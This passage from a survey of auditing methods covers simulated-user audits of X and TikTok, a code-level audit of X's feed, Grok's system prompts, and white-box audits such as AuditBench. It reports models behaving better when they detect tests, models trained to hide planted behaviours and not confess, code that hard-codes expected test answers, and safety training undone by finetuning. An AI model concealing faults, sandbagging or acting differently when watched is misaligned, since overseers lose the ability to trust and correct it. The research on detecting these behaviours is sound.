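A platform that spots a fake account can block it, and the auditor then loses data. X locked some accounts until they confirmed an email address. Morosini and colleagues found no sign that locks were more common in one experimental group than another, so they should not have biased comparisons between groups. TikTok banned none of the 68 accounts. Auditors generally try to give their accounts a human pace, irregular hours and a location that fits the persona.

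A platform that detects simulated accounts without blocking them would be a bigger problem for an audit than one that blocks them. It could show the accounts a different feed, and the auditor would then be measuring how the platform treats suspected bots. Counting blocked accounts can't rule this out, but auditors can check for it by comparing a sample of their results with feeds that real users donate.

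A chatbot may itself notice that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of test and real conversations. The best models told them apart far better than chance, though not as well as people did. Anthropic has reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during tests that it thought it was being tested. Auditor agents tend to reveal that they are running a test, because the companies they invent are often too tidy and give the target an obvious chance to misbehave.

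A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is. Auditors can discard conversations in which the model mentions a test, but it may detect signs of one without mentioning them. Copying details from real conversations makes a scenario more convincing. Bridget's short questions would have been hard to distinguish from a real child's.

### When a model does the grading

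Two language models labelled the replies of the simulated customers' assistants. They agreed well on whether a reply promoted the operator's option (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.60). Two people who labelled 300 replies also agreed less on the second question (0.90 and 0.69 on a similar scale). Jiang and colleagues report that the models' shared label matched the people's 96% of the time, but only on the 252 replies where the two people had agreed, which were presumably the easier ones.

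Even 96% accuracy can be too low when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that a model deceives its user in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and that a judge gives the right verdict 96% of the time on deceptive and honest conversations alike. The judge will flag nearly all of the 10 deceptive conversations, but also about 40 of the 990 honest ones. About four in five flagged transcripts are false alarms, so an auditor who published the raw count would overstate the number of deceptive conversations roughly fivefold.

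Mistakes by the model that steers the accounts matter too, because they change how the accounts behave. In the TikTok audit, GPT-4.1 correctly identified a video's topic at least 95% of the time and the opinion expressed in it at least 90% of the time. But the researchers had found most of these test videos by searching for phrases such as "debunking flat-earth theory", and videos in an ordinary feed are often less explicit.

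### Whom false accounts affect

An invented user of a chatbot only uses some of the company's computing time, but one on a social network can affect other people. The simulated accounts on X gave real authors about 14,000 likes that didn't come from real people, which may also have moved some political posts up in other users' feeds just after an election. The effect is small when spread over hundreds of thousands of decisions, and the researchers limited it by never letting the accounts post. They write that accounts that post would need much more careful ethical review.

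Tests with invented children could also feed harmful answers into future models, so the Center for Countering Digital Hate switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations. The material is hard on the people who read it, too. The Center's head told the Associated Press that he had cried over the suicide notes ChatGPT wrote for Bridget.

Companies also use this method on each other. Meta's contractors reportedly posed as teenagers to put high-risk prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). Researchers usually defend false accounts by arguing that the public learns something it could not learn otherwise. That defence is weaker for a competitor, which can keep the results to itself.

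## Code audits: reading X's published recommendation code

The agent audit of X measured how the "For You" feed differed from the "Following" feed, but it could not show which part of X's software caused the difference. Code audits, which look for the cause in the software, are very rare, mostly because companies seldom let outsiders read their code. Only one of the 176 studies in *WEIRD Audits?* was a code audit, and it examined 59 open-source news apps.

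X published part of its recommendation code in March 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter, and updated it in July 2023 and September 2025. At the first release, its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone could determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show users. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines how far this is possible with the September 2025 version, which is about 615,000 lines long. By then X had connected the feed to Grok, a language model from xAI, another of Musk's companies.

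### From the timeline backwards

There is too much code to read in full, and it doesn't include the most important numbers, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from what a user sees.

1. They listed the parts of the system that X had described as live or new in its help pages and its staff's posts. They used these statements only to decide where to look, never as evidence.
2. They opened the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each part on the list.
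3. They checked that the current feed could actually reach each part. If nothing called a piece of code, they set it aside.
4. They traced every piece of information a part used back to its origin, until they found the origin or the trail left the published code.
5. They put each part into one of four classes and recorded every place where the trail had left the code as a "dead-end".

X published the 2025 update as a single batch of changes, with 65,319 lines added and 3,195 removed, so the auditors could compare the two versions to see what was new. They also had Claude models search the code for definitions and references, and checked every claim against the code themselves.

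| Class | What the auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III. Interface only | That the code calls another system, and what comes back | The component that attaches Grok's labels to each post |
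| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The internal table that lists "evergreen" posts |

The Class I formula starts from a number $r$, which is high if other important accounts follow the account, and calculates

$$130 + 5.21 \ln(r),$$

rounded and kept between 0 and 100. An account with $r = 0.001$ scores 94, before a penalty for accounts that follow far more people than follow them. Anyone can repeat this calculation. But X has not published the data from which it computes $r$, so even here an outsider cannot work out a real account's score.

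In the Class II example, the code contains a default value of 0.75. X can replace the default while the system is running and use different values for different groups of users.

### One reply's path through the feed

Bekavac and Mayer traced a hypothetical post through the system. It is a reply from someone the viewer does not follow, and its author has a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of its Premium subscription.

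X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time someone opens the feed. The reply enters through one of about 35 sources that search outside the viewer's network. Unpublished settings determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies. The reply must be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it already. Both rules are written directly into the code, so they belong to Class I.

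The system then attaches more information to the reply: the author's checkmark, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched this part on, Grok's labels. All three come from services whose code X has not released.

Next, a model called Navi estimates 15 probabilities, such as the chance that this viewer will like the post or reply to it. The post's score is a weighted sum of these estimates:

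$$S = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_{15}p_{15}.$$

Each $p$ is a probability and each $w$ is a ranking weight, a number that X sets in its configuration. (Ranking weights are different from Navi's own learned weights.)

The code then multiplies the reply's score by a default factor of 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the account, and by another default factor of 0.75 because the post is a reply. Together these leave $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$ of the original score. With these defaults alone, the reply would need a base score about 1.78 times as high to match an original post from an account the viewer follows.

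Four more filters, if X has switched them on, remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system combines the surviving posts with advertisements and about twenty other modules, including a row of videos from a product whose code is missing entirely.

The figure of 0.5625 is exact, but it is a fraction of an unknown score, and X may be using other factors.

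### Where the trail ends

The audit found 13 dead-ends in code that the current feed can reach.

| Missing from the release | What auditors cannot find out |
|---|---|
| Two ranking models, Navi and its alternative Phoenix | How X scores posts, and how much a checkmark counts |
| The services that supply interest-match scores, and the data and settings behind reputation scores | How these scores affect ranking |
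| Grok's prompts and model, its label definitions, and the key to its topic codes | How a post comes to be labelled "spam" or "low quality" |
| The source of the evergreen table, the contents of the evergreen video index, and the source of three other kinds of verification | Who or what gets special treatment, and by which criteria |
| The video product | Which rules apply to those videos |
| The values of 30 ranking weights, and the on/off switches for several components | Which behaviour X rewards, and which components run at all |

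The published code sets all 30 ranking weights to 0.0. X can't be using these values, because every post would then score zero. They are placeholders for the real values, which are in a configuration that X did not release.

The list of weights is still somewhat informative. The code allows the weight for reporting a post to be zero or negative but never positive, so a predicted report cannot raise a post's score. An auditor can't tell how much it lowers the score, if at all. Phoenix, which is off by default, also predicts whether a viewer will take a screenshot, and the code treats this as a positive signal.

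"Evergreen" posts are ones that X selects for additional routes into the feed. The code switches these routes off by default and doesn't explain how X selects the posts. If the routes are on in practice, some posts have an advantage that users don't know about.

Some of these omissions are reasonable, since spammers or competitors could exploit the details. But Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot tell from the release whether a particular omission was justified.

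The third step of the method, checking what the feed can reach, prevented a serious mistake. X had left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository, but the 2025 feed does not use them. Their code refers to 36 parameters that are defined in the July 2023 version but not in the 2025 version, so they could be mistaken for 36 more dead-ends. They include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who had simply searched the code for suspicious words might have accused X of suppressing its competitors, based on code that the feed no longer reaches.

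X has also changed how it treats paid checkmarks. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version removes those boosts from the feed but includes the checkmark among the inputs to Navi. The model may have learned to favour these authors, to mark them down or to ignore the checkmark. Auditors can no longer read the default size of the advantage in the code and would have to measure any effect.

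### A label that counts politics

When X switches on the Grok layer, every post in the ranking pipeline gets 13 annotations. One is the post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and it does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that used it.

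However, the system can count how many left, right and neutral posts it serves in each request, and record the counts with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default. X has not disclosed whether it has turned the logging on, or whether other systems, such as advertising, read the counts. The counts could reveal a good deal about a person's political interests, even though the label never changes what that person sees.

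An agent audit of the feed could not have found this, because such an audit cannot detect a label that doesn't affect the feed. Outsiders could have noticed it only in the code. The finding that the label had no effect is weaker, since it covers only the published part of the system.

### What the code shows about a language model

The code shows the names of Grok's labels and how the feed uses them. The labels include a "slop score" and a "sunny score". The code doesn't define either score and only receives the values that Grok assigns.

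A label's name is also poor evidence of what the label measures. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. When Muse tries to open a blocked web address, it receives a message that the address is on a "safety blocklist". Someone posted files from the system online, and they show that the list includes the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

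Older moderation software was easier to examine. For its 2023 abuse classifier, Twitter published the training code and the eight labels, but not the learned weights or the data. A researcher who later got access to the weights would have known what kind of model it was and could have studied which posts it classified as abusive. The Grok-based system labels each post once and stores the result, but a second run may produce a different label. An auditor examining a past decision therefore needs the stored label as well as the model.

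Bekavac and Mayer suggest that X could move Grok's labels from Class III to Class II by publishing the prompts, the training objectives and figures on how well each label performs. Class II seems too generous, because it means that an auditor can read the logic and lacks only some values. With Grok's weights still secret, an auditor could read a prompt for flagging low-quality posts and still not know which posts Grok flags. A large sample of labelled posts would probably be more useful than the prompt.

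In January 2026, X published a separate, rewritten repository, which the audit does not cover. In the accompanying description, X (2026) says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules. A model based on Grok now predicts what users will do from their past actions. In a May update, X added a small trained version of the model that outsiders can run.

Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued that this made the code less revealing than before. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he explains that a model trained to predict likes and replies learns to favour posts that make people angry, and that populist and right-wing posts benefit most. A slant could then arise without anyone writing a political preference into the code. This is plausible, but the published code cannot confirm it. Testing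 it would require the trained model that X uses or a good experiment on the feed.

X filled one of the biggest gaps on 13 August 2026, when it released working ranking weights for the new system. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and sharing a post by copying its link 20. Muting the author has a weight of −58.8, and reporting the post −234. The factor for accounts the viewer does not follow is 0.75, the same as the default in the older code.

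Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X explained the next day that the system multiplies each weight by the probability that the viewer will take that action, not by the number of people who have already taken it, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much still depends on the model. Suppose that it gives a post a 4% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 0.002% chance of a report. Ignoring all other actions, the score is

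$$0.5 \times 0.04 + 5 \times 0.005 - 234 \times 0.00002 \approx 0.040.$$

If the model estimates a 0.02% chance of a report instead, the score falls to about −0.002, and the post will probably disappear from this viewer's feed. The ranking weights are the same in both cases. To predict what X will show someone, an outsider needs the model's estimates, which depend on its learned weights and the viewer's history. According to Antipov, the August release includes the code that trains and runs the model, along with synthetic data and smaller configurations for experiments. These are useful for studying how such a model works, but they don't reproduce the estimates behind a real user's feed.

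The published ranking weights may soon be out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted in 2023 that platforms often adjust these weights, and that Twitter had already changed its published file once since the release.

### Grok's published instructions

Grok is also a chatbot, and xAI has published system prompts for it since 2025. The company promised to do so in May of that year, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt and bypassed its review process, and that the public would be able to comment on every future change.

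The first big test came in July 2025, when Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, read the published prompt and found an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. He guessed that this line and a neighbouring one had caused the problem. Two days later, he noted that, according to the official explanation, different instructions were to blame. One of them, which described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, had never appeared in the published prompts.

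So the public had been reading an incomplete record, and only found out because the company said so. Even the full prompt might not have explained the cause. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small prompt change could do this to other companies' models. If Bicking is right, part of the explanation is how xAI trained Grok, which can't be learned from reading any prompt.

The publication was more useful for following repairs. Users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before it gave an opinion on a controversial subject such as Israel and Gaza. xAI explained that the model identified itself as an xAI product and searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". Outsiders could read the new wording on the code-sharing website GitHub, but they had discovered the problem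 by using the chatbot and would have to use it again to test whether the instruction worked.

Anyone can ask a chatbot for its system prompt and compare the answer with the published text, but the answer may be unreliable. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first thought this was a deliberate restriction, then considered that it might be a display error. When Heavy produced text, that text might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found through a search. Willison recommended that xAI automatically publish each new prompt when it goes into use, because someone was evidently copying the prompts by hand.

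### Is it the code that runs?

The same doubt applies to X's recommendation code, which runs on the company's own servers. Readers of the published files have to trust X that the servers run the same program. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023), Messing saw nothing to suggest that the published parts were inauthentic. That is mildly reassuring, but a company could publish authentic code and run a modified version.

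The published code could also fall behind the code X runs. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. X did not substantially update the public repository from July 2023 to September 2025, and at that pace it would have made between 400 and 800 changes in that time. For the rewritten version, Musk promised monthly releases with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

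Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the app runs on it. Ten days later, X had not named any reviewers or described a procedure, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026). Pensler's *Auf GitHub* mentions that unnamed researchers saw the code before the August release, but seeing the code early does not show what the servers run.

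Confirming that X runs the code it published would require access to its servers. Reviewers could build the program from the published files and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the program in use. They could also run a sample of past requests through the published code, with the same data and settings, and see whether it produces the same feeds. The second check is better because an identical program can still behave differently with other settings or another model.

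Without X's help, outsiders can test only a few of the simple rules. For example, the 2025 code removes posts older than 48 hours from the main ranking. If a scraping audit had found many older posts among the ranked ones, the published code would not have described the feed accurately. Finding none would have been only weak evidence that it did, since many different programs could contain the same rule.

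The problem is much smaller for software that people run on their own computers. In July 2026, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's tool for programmers, could upload the whole folder they started it in. One person reported that it had uploaded their passwords, documents and photos. xAI turned off the uploads and published the tool's code, more than 844,000 lines. Willison found remnants of the upload function in the code, one of which now only returned an error message. Users can build the tool from this code and so know which program they are running, but anything it sends to Grok still goes to a model on someone else's servers.

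### X from inside and from outside

The experiment by Morosini and colleagues can't show whether the extra right-leaning and toxic posts in "For You" came from the sources of candidate posts, the ranking weights, the model or the paid checkmarks. Bekavac and Mayer found mechanisms that could have such effects, but they could not tell how strong the mechanisms were, or even whether X had switched them on.

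The two studies describe different systems, so one does not necessarily explain the other. The simulated users browsed X in November 2024, and the audited code dates from September 2025. Musk announced a major overhaul of the recommendation system on 19 December 2024, three weeks after the experiment ended, and in May 2025 he said that a light version of Grok would replace the algorithm. The August 2026 ranking weights belong to a third system.

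The unused political label is therefore not evidence against the experiment's result. Even if the dates had matched, both findings could be true, because a feed with no political rule can still show more right-leaning posts if those posts get more replies. The tendency also predates Grok. Bekavac and Mayer cite a Twitter study, published in 2022, which found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries.

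The two methods would be more informative if auditors planned them together. For instance, the 2025 code passes the viewer's Premium status to the system that sets the ranking parameters, but nobody can tell from the code alone whether paying users get a different feed. Auditors could test this by giving a set of simulated users the same persona and buying Premium for a random half of them. If the two halves saw different posts, the auditors would know the size of the effect and which settings to ask X for, perhaps using researchers' rights to data under EU law. They would need to do both within a few weeks, before X changed the feed again.

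## Access to model internals: tests on models with planted faults

Several parts of X's code could not be traced further because they relied on models whose weights the company had kept secret. White-box access would give an auditor those weights. But nobody can read billions of numbers the way they would read a program, so it is not obvious how much more an auditor would find with the weights than by questioning the model. Researchers have tried to measure the difference by planting faults in models and counting how many an auditor detects.

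### What questioning can miss

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues see this as a basic weakness of black-box audits. Some models have a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and an auditor who doesn't try the trigger won't see it.

They also object that an auditor working from outside cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. (AI Forensics could distinguish Copilot's filter from its model only because of a label in the web page.) They add that a developer who knows the auditor's questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault, and that asking the model for its reasons helps little, because the reasons language models give often differ from what determined the answer.

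An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Outside researchers have already used this method on open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor with the weights can also train the model further. Training on a small number of harmful examples has undone some models' safety training, which shows that the safety training had hidden a dangerous ability without removing it.

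The auditor can also study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect answers and look for pandering, but one with white-box access can also train a small classifier to predict from the internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably can't tailor its answers to the user's politics, even in conversations the auditor never tried. I expect the classifier to succeed on most models, though.

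After a model processes the statement "I'm a conservative", its internal state almost certainly encodes that information, but finding it there does not show that the model uses it to flatter the user.

### Why queries still come first

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access. They agree that queries are often not enough, and they cite Casper and colleagues on what queries fail to explain. They argue mainly against audits that examine something other than the trained model.

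An auditor might see only the training data, the training procedure, or what Cen and Alur call the model's skeleton, meaning its structure without the weights. Their example of a skeleton is X's published code. But developers can produce many models from the same data, procedure or skeleton, and those models may differ in accuracy or fairness, so the auditor has to test a particular model to learn how it behaves.

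Queries also have practical advantages. They reveal little about trade secrets, and an auditor can use them before release to test how a model handles situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works on models with different designs. An auditor can query a model thousands of times. A company's hiring staff would have little time for thousands of test applications and could easily fake their decisions.

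Black-box results can differ from a system's behaviour in practice, because the API and the chat window can give different results and some models can distinguish tests from real use. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour. They also list the match between audit evidence and deployed behaviour as a topic for future work.

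They also accept that auditors cannot learn from queries why a developer made a choice. Around 2017, Facebook's feed gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of it only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have questioned the weighting years earlier.

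How much further access an auditor needs depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. A company gains by revealing as little as possible if the auditor must prove that its model breaks a rule, but it has a reason to give auditors more access if it must prove that the model complies.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 faulty behaviours across a set of models, then compared auditing tools on them. One model, for example, invents citations on AI safety, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

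All the models in the main test are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 showed that behaviour.

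Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess. They trained half the models on conversations with the confession edited out. For the other half, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and these models confessed less often. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

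The auditor agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and then named ten possible behaviours. Another model judged whether any of the ten matched the planted one. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

The test is lenient because it allows ten guesses, and nine can be wrong without penalty. Because every model has a planted behaviour, AuditBench also cannot show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

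### Two of the tools, step by step

By default, the agent could chat with the target and add to its system prompt. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time. The most successful was a black-box tool that has the target continue pieces of text:

1. The agent asks for 20 or 100 texts and can add a hint about the subject.
2. A separate copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the openings of that many varied texts.
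3. The target continues each opening for up to 128 tokens. The input lacks the usual markers that tell a model that a user has spoken and an assistant should reply.
4. The agent reads all the results and follows up anything suspicious in ordinary chat.

The models had learned to keep quiet as an assistant, and that training may have less effect on text that is not a conversation.

One of the white-box tools uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable subject:

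1. The researchers run the target on 50 general questions and record the activity in one of its layers at every token.
2. The autoencoder identifies the 50 strongest features at each token. Each feature comes with a short description.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removes features that concern only things like syntax, and then drops tokens whose remaining features have no common theme.
4. The agent reads the list and uses it to choose its questions.

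The agent cannot change the 50 questions, so the tool may miss a behaviour that none of them touches on.

### What the agent found

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing texts, with generated openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated contexts | 53.2% |
| Replies that start with words chosen for the target, with generated examples | 51.6% |
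| Any one of these three techniques, with the agent writing its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The Petri summaries worked better than ordinary chat for some behaviours and worse for others. For models that defer to mistaken users, the agent identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 with ordinary chat. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it did so in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries and 60 with ordinary chat. The researchers had used Petri's standard scenarios, many of which are about sabotage and have little to do with the planted behaviours.

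The results for white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average of five white-box tools, compared with ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Edited conversations only | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Edited conversations only | About 34% for both |
| Documents | Confessions as bad examples too | 3.5 points lower |
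| Conversations | Confessions as bad examples too | 3.8 points lower |

The best black-box tool also did best on models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. For the models in the last row, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

White-box tools made a large difference in a few cases. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. However, two black-box tools succeeded in 15. The model was also one of 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools.

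None of the white-box tools helped with the target model that favours Anthropic's staff. When made to write the user's messages, the target wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the target had been trained.

### Why good evidence may not help

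Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether a tool's output contained useful evidence, regardless of how the agent used it. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask for text continuations but had to write the openings itself, it never asked for any. When it could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway. Automatically generating many varied inputs solved much of this problem.

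A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Targets steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and agents wasted time investigating these.

In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. The feature list did not mention cheating, so the agent needed to think of it on its own. A stronger agent might do better, so some of the white-box tools' poor results may be due to the agent used, Claude Haiku 4.5.

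### How public is "black-box" access?

The three best tools don't need the weights, but they do need more control over how text enters the model than the public usually has. The 58.0% result therefore does not mean that public access is enough for an audit. A chat window normally gives the model whatever a person types as a user's message, and the model replies as an assistant. The person usually cannot remove this structure, write the start of the reply or make the model play the user.

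Sheshadri and colleagues liken the default tools to what most APIs offer. Even in the tests behind the 35.5% figure, therefore, the agent could add to the system prompt, which users of a chat window cannot do. An auditor who wanted the best black-box tools for a commercial model might have to negotiate with the company for them, although the company could provide them without revealing the model's weights.

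AuditBench also does not refute Casper and colleagues, because its white-box tools read or altered the target model's internal activity, but none searched for inputs by calculation or trained the model further.

### Retraining a model to see what it learns quickly

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested further training as an auditing method. A model that already has a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it openly. The auditor writes a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them briefly, allowing only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable numbers to change. Another model scores how strongly the behaviour now appears. The result is

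$$R = \frac{\text{score when a fraction } p \text{ can change}}{\text{score when all can change}}.$$

If $R$ is near 1 for a small $p$, the model probably had the behaviour already. The auditor also needs a comparison, either with another model or with behaviours that nobody suspects.

The researchers planted five behaviours, such as leaving out safety warnings, in small models. The models showed these behaviours only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting tricks could not distinguish these models from clean ones. Training 5% of the models' parameters did distinguish them for all five behaviours, though only weakly for laziness.

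They also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes pretends to have run code. Other researchers had discovered this only through a large automated search for prompts. With 5% free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for pretending to have run code and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. This fits the theory, but Qwen's safety training may also have made outbursts and drug advice harder to teach than false claims about code.

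The auditor has to suspect the behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. They suggest that companies could offer it through the fine-tuning APIs that some already have.

### Stroke predictions with planted errors

AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't measure how often an auditor agent raises false alarms on them. Liu and Yang (2026) measured both detection and false alarms in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, but the audited models were much simpler programs that estimate a stroke patient's risk of death or dependency from 25 facts, such as age and blood pressure.

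Liu and Yang trained eight clean models on data from a large clinical trial and made three flawed copies of each. The first copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients by 1 on the log-odds scale, which would turn a 50% risk into 27%. The second reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third added an abrupt jump in risk, for example at a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but it was not told which models had flaws.

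GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three failed runs were all on the model with the smallest reversal. Runs on the same model always agreed, so the 72 runs count as only 24 independent ones, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang had written for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The prompt had also told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds to report, so the test does not show how well it would find a kind it had not been told about.

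The false alarms were much worse than Liu and Yang had expected. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something real but small, such as a slight jump in risk in a model that works in steps. About 15% of all checked reports described something the program could not find in the model at all.

When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But it also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, so someone who does not know whether a model has a serious flaw cannot assume that the first item on the list is one. Each report is specific enough, though, for a program to check it with more queries before anyone reads the list.

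In a small white-box part of the test, GPT-6 Astra also received the weights of two networks without planted flaws. It described them about as accurately as it had with queries alone ($R^2$ of 0.951 against 0.947, where 1 is a perfect match), but this does not show whether weights help to find flaws. The success with queries may not carry over to language models either, because an auditor can vary 25 inputs systematically but cannot test every possible text.

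### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Researchers plant faults because they need to know the right answer to score an audit. But planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be more spread out. It would also be unlikely to come with 40,000 documents describing it. Those documents may be why text continuation worked so well on the models trained on them.

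Planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because the AuditBench models were trained not to admit their behaviour, whereas many ordinary faults, such as flattery, are visible in any long conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their training methods produces models most like future ones, and they recommend testing auditing tools on models trained with several of these methods.

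Some models may barely show the faults planted in them. When Kane and colleagues screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, only seven clearly showed their intended behaviour. An auditor who misses a behaviour that the model rarely shows has not necessarily done badly.

AuditBench also had a fault that nobody had planted. In about a fifth of the 11,060 audit transcripts the researchers scanned, the target had continued past its own reply and written the user's next message. Queries were enough to reveal this fault, but tracing it to the training data required outside-the-box access. In the training set that included confessions as bad examples, about 11% of the pairs had a user's message in place of an assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

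### Reading a model's activity as text

White-box tools have changed since AuditBench. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One writes a description of the model's internal activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate.

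The tool found cases in which Claude appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Internal access helped here because an auditor reading only the transcripts would have treated those conversations as ordinary. Agents with the tool also did better than agents without it on one automated benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model. However, the tool's training does not directly require its descriptions to be true, and the researchers used other methods to corroborate their findings.

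*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) said that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards more immediate safety work. It also said that turning internal activity into text was proving practical and that monitors based on this were already in use, but were not reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team, described a similar change of direction.

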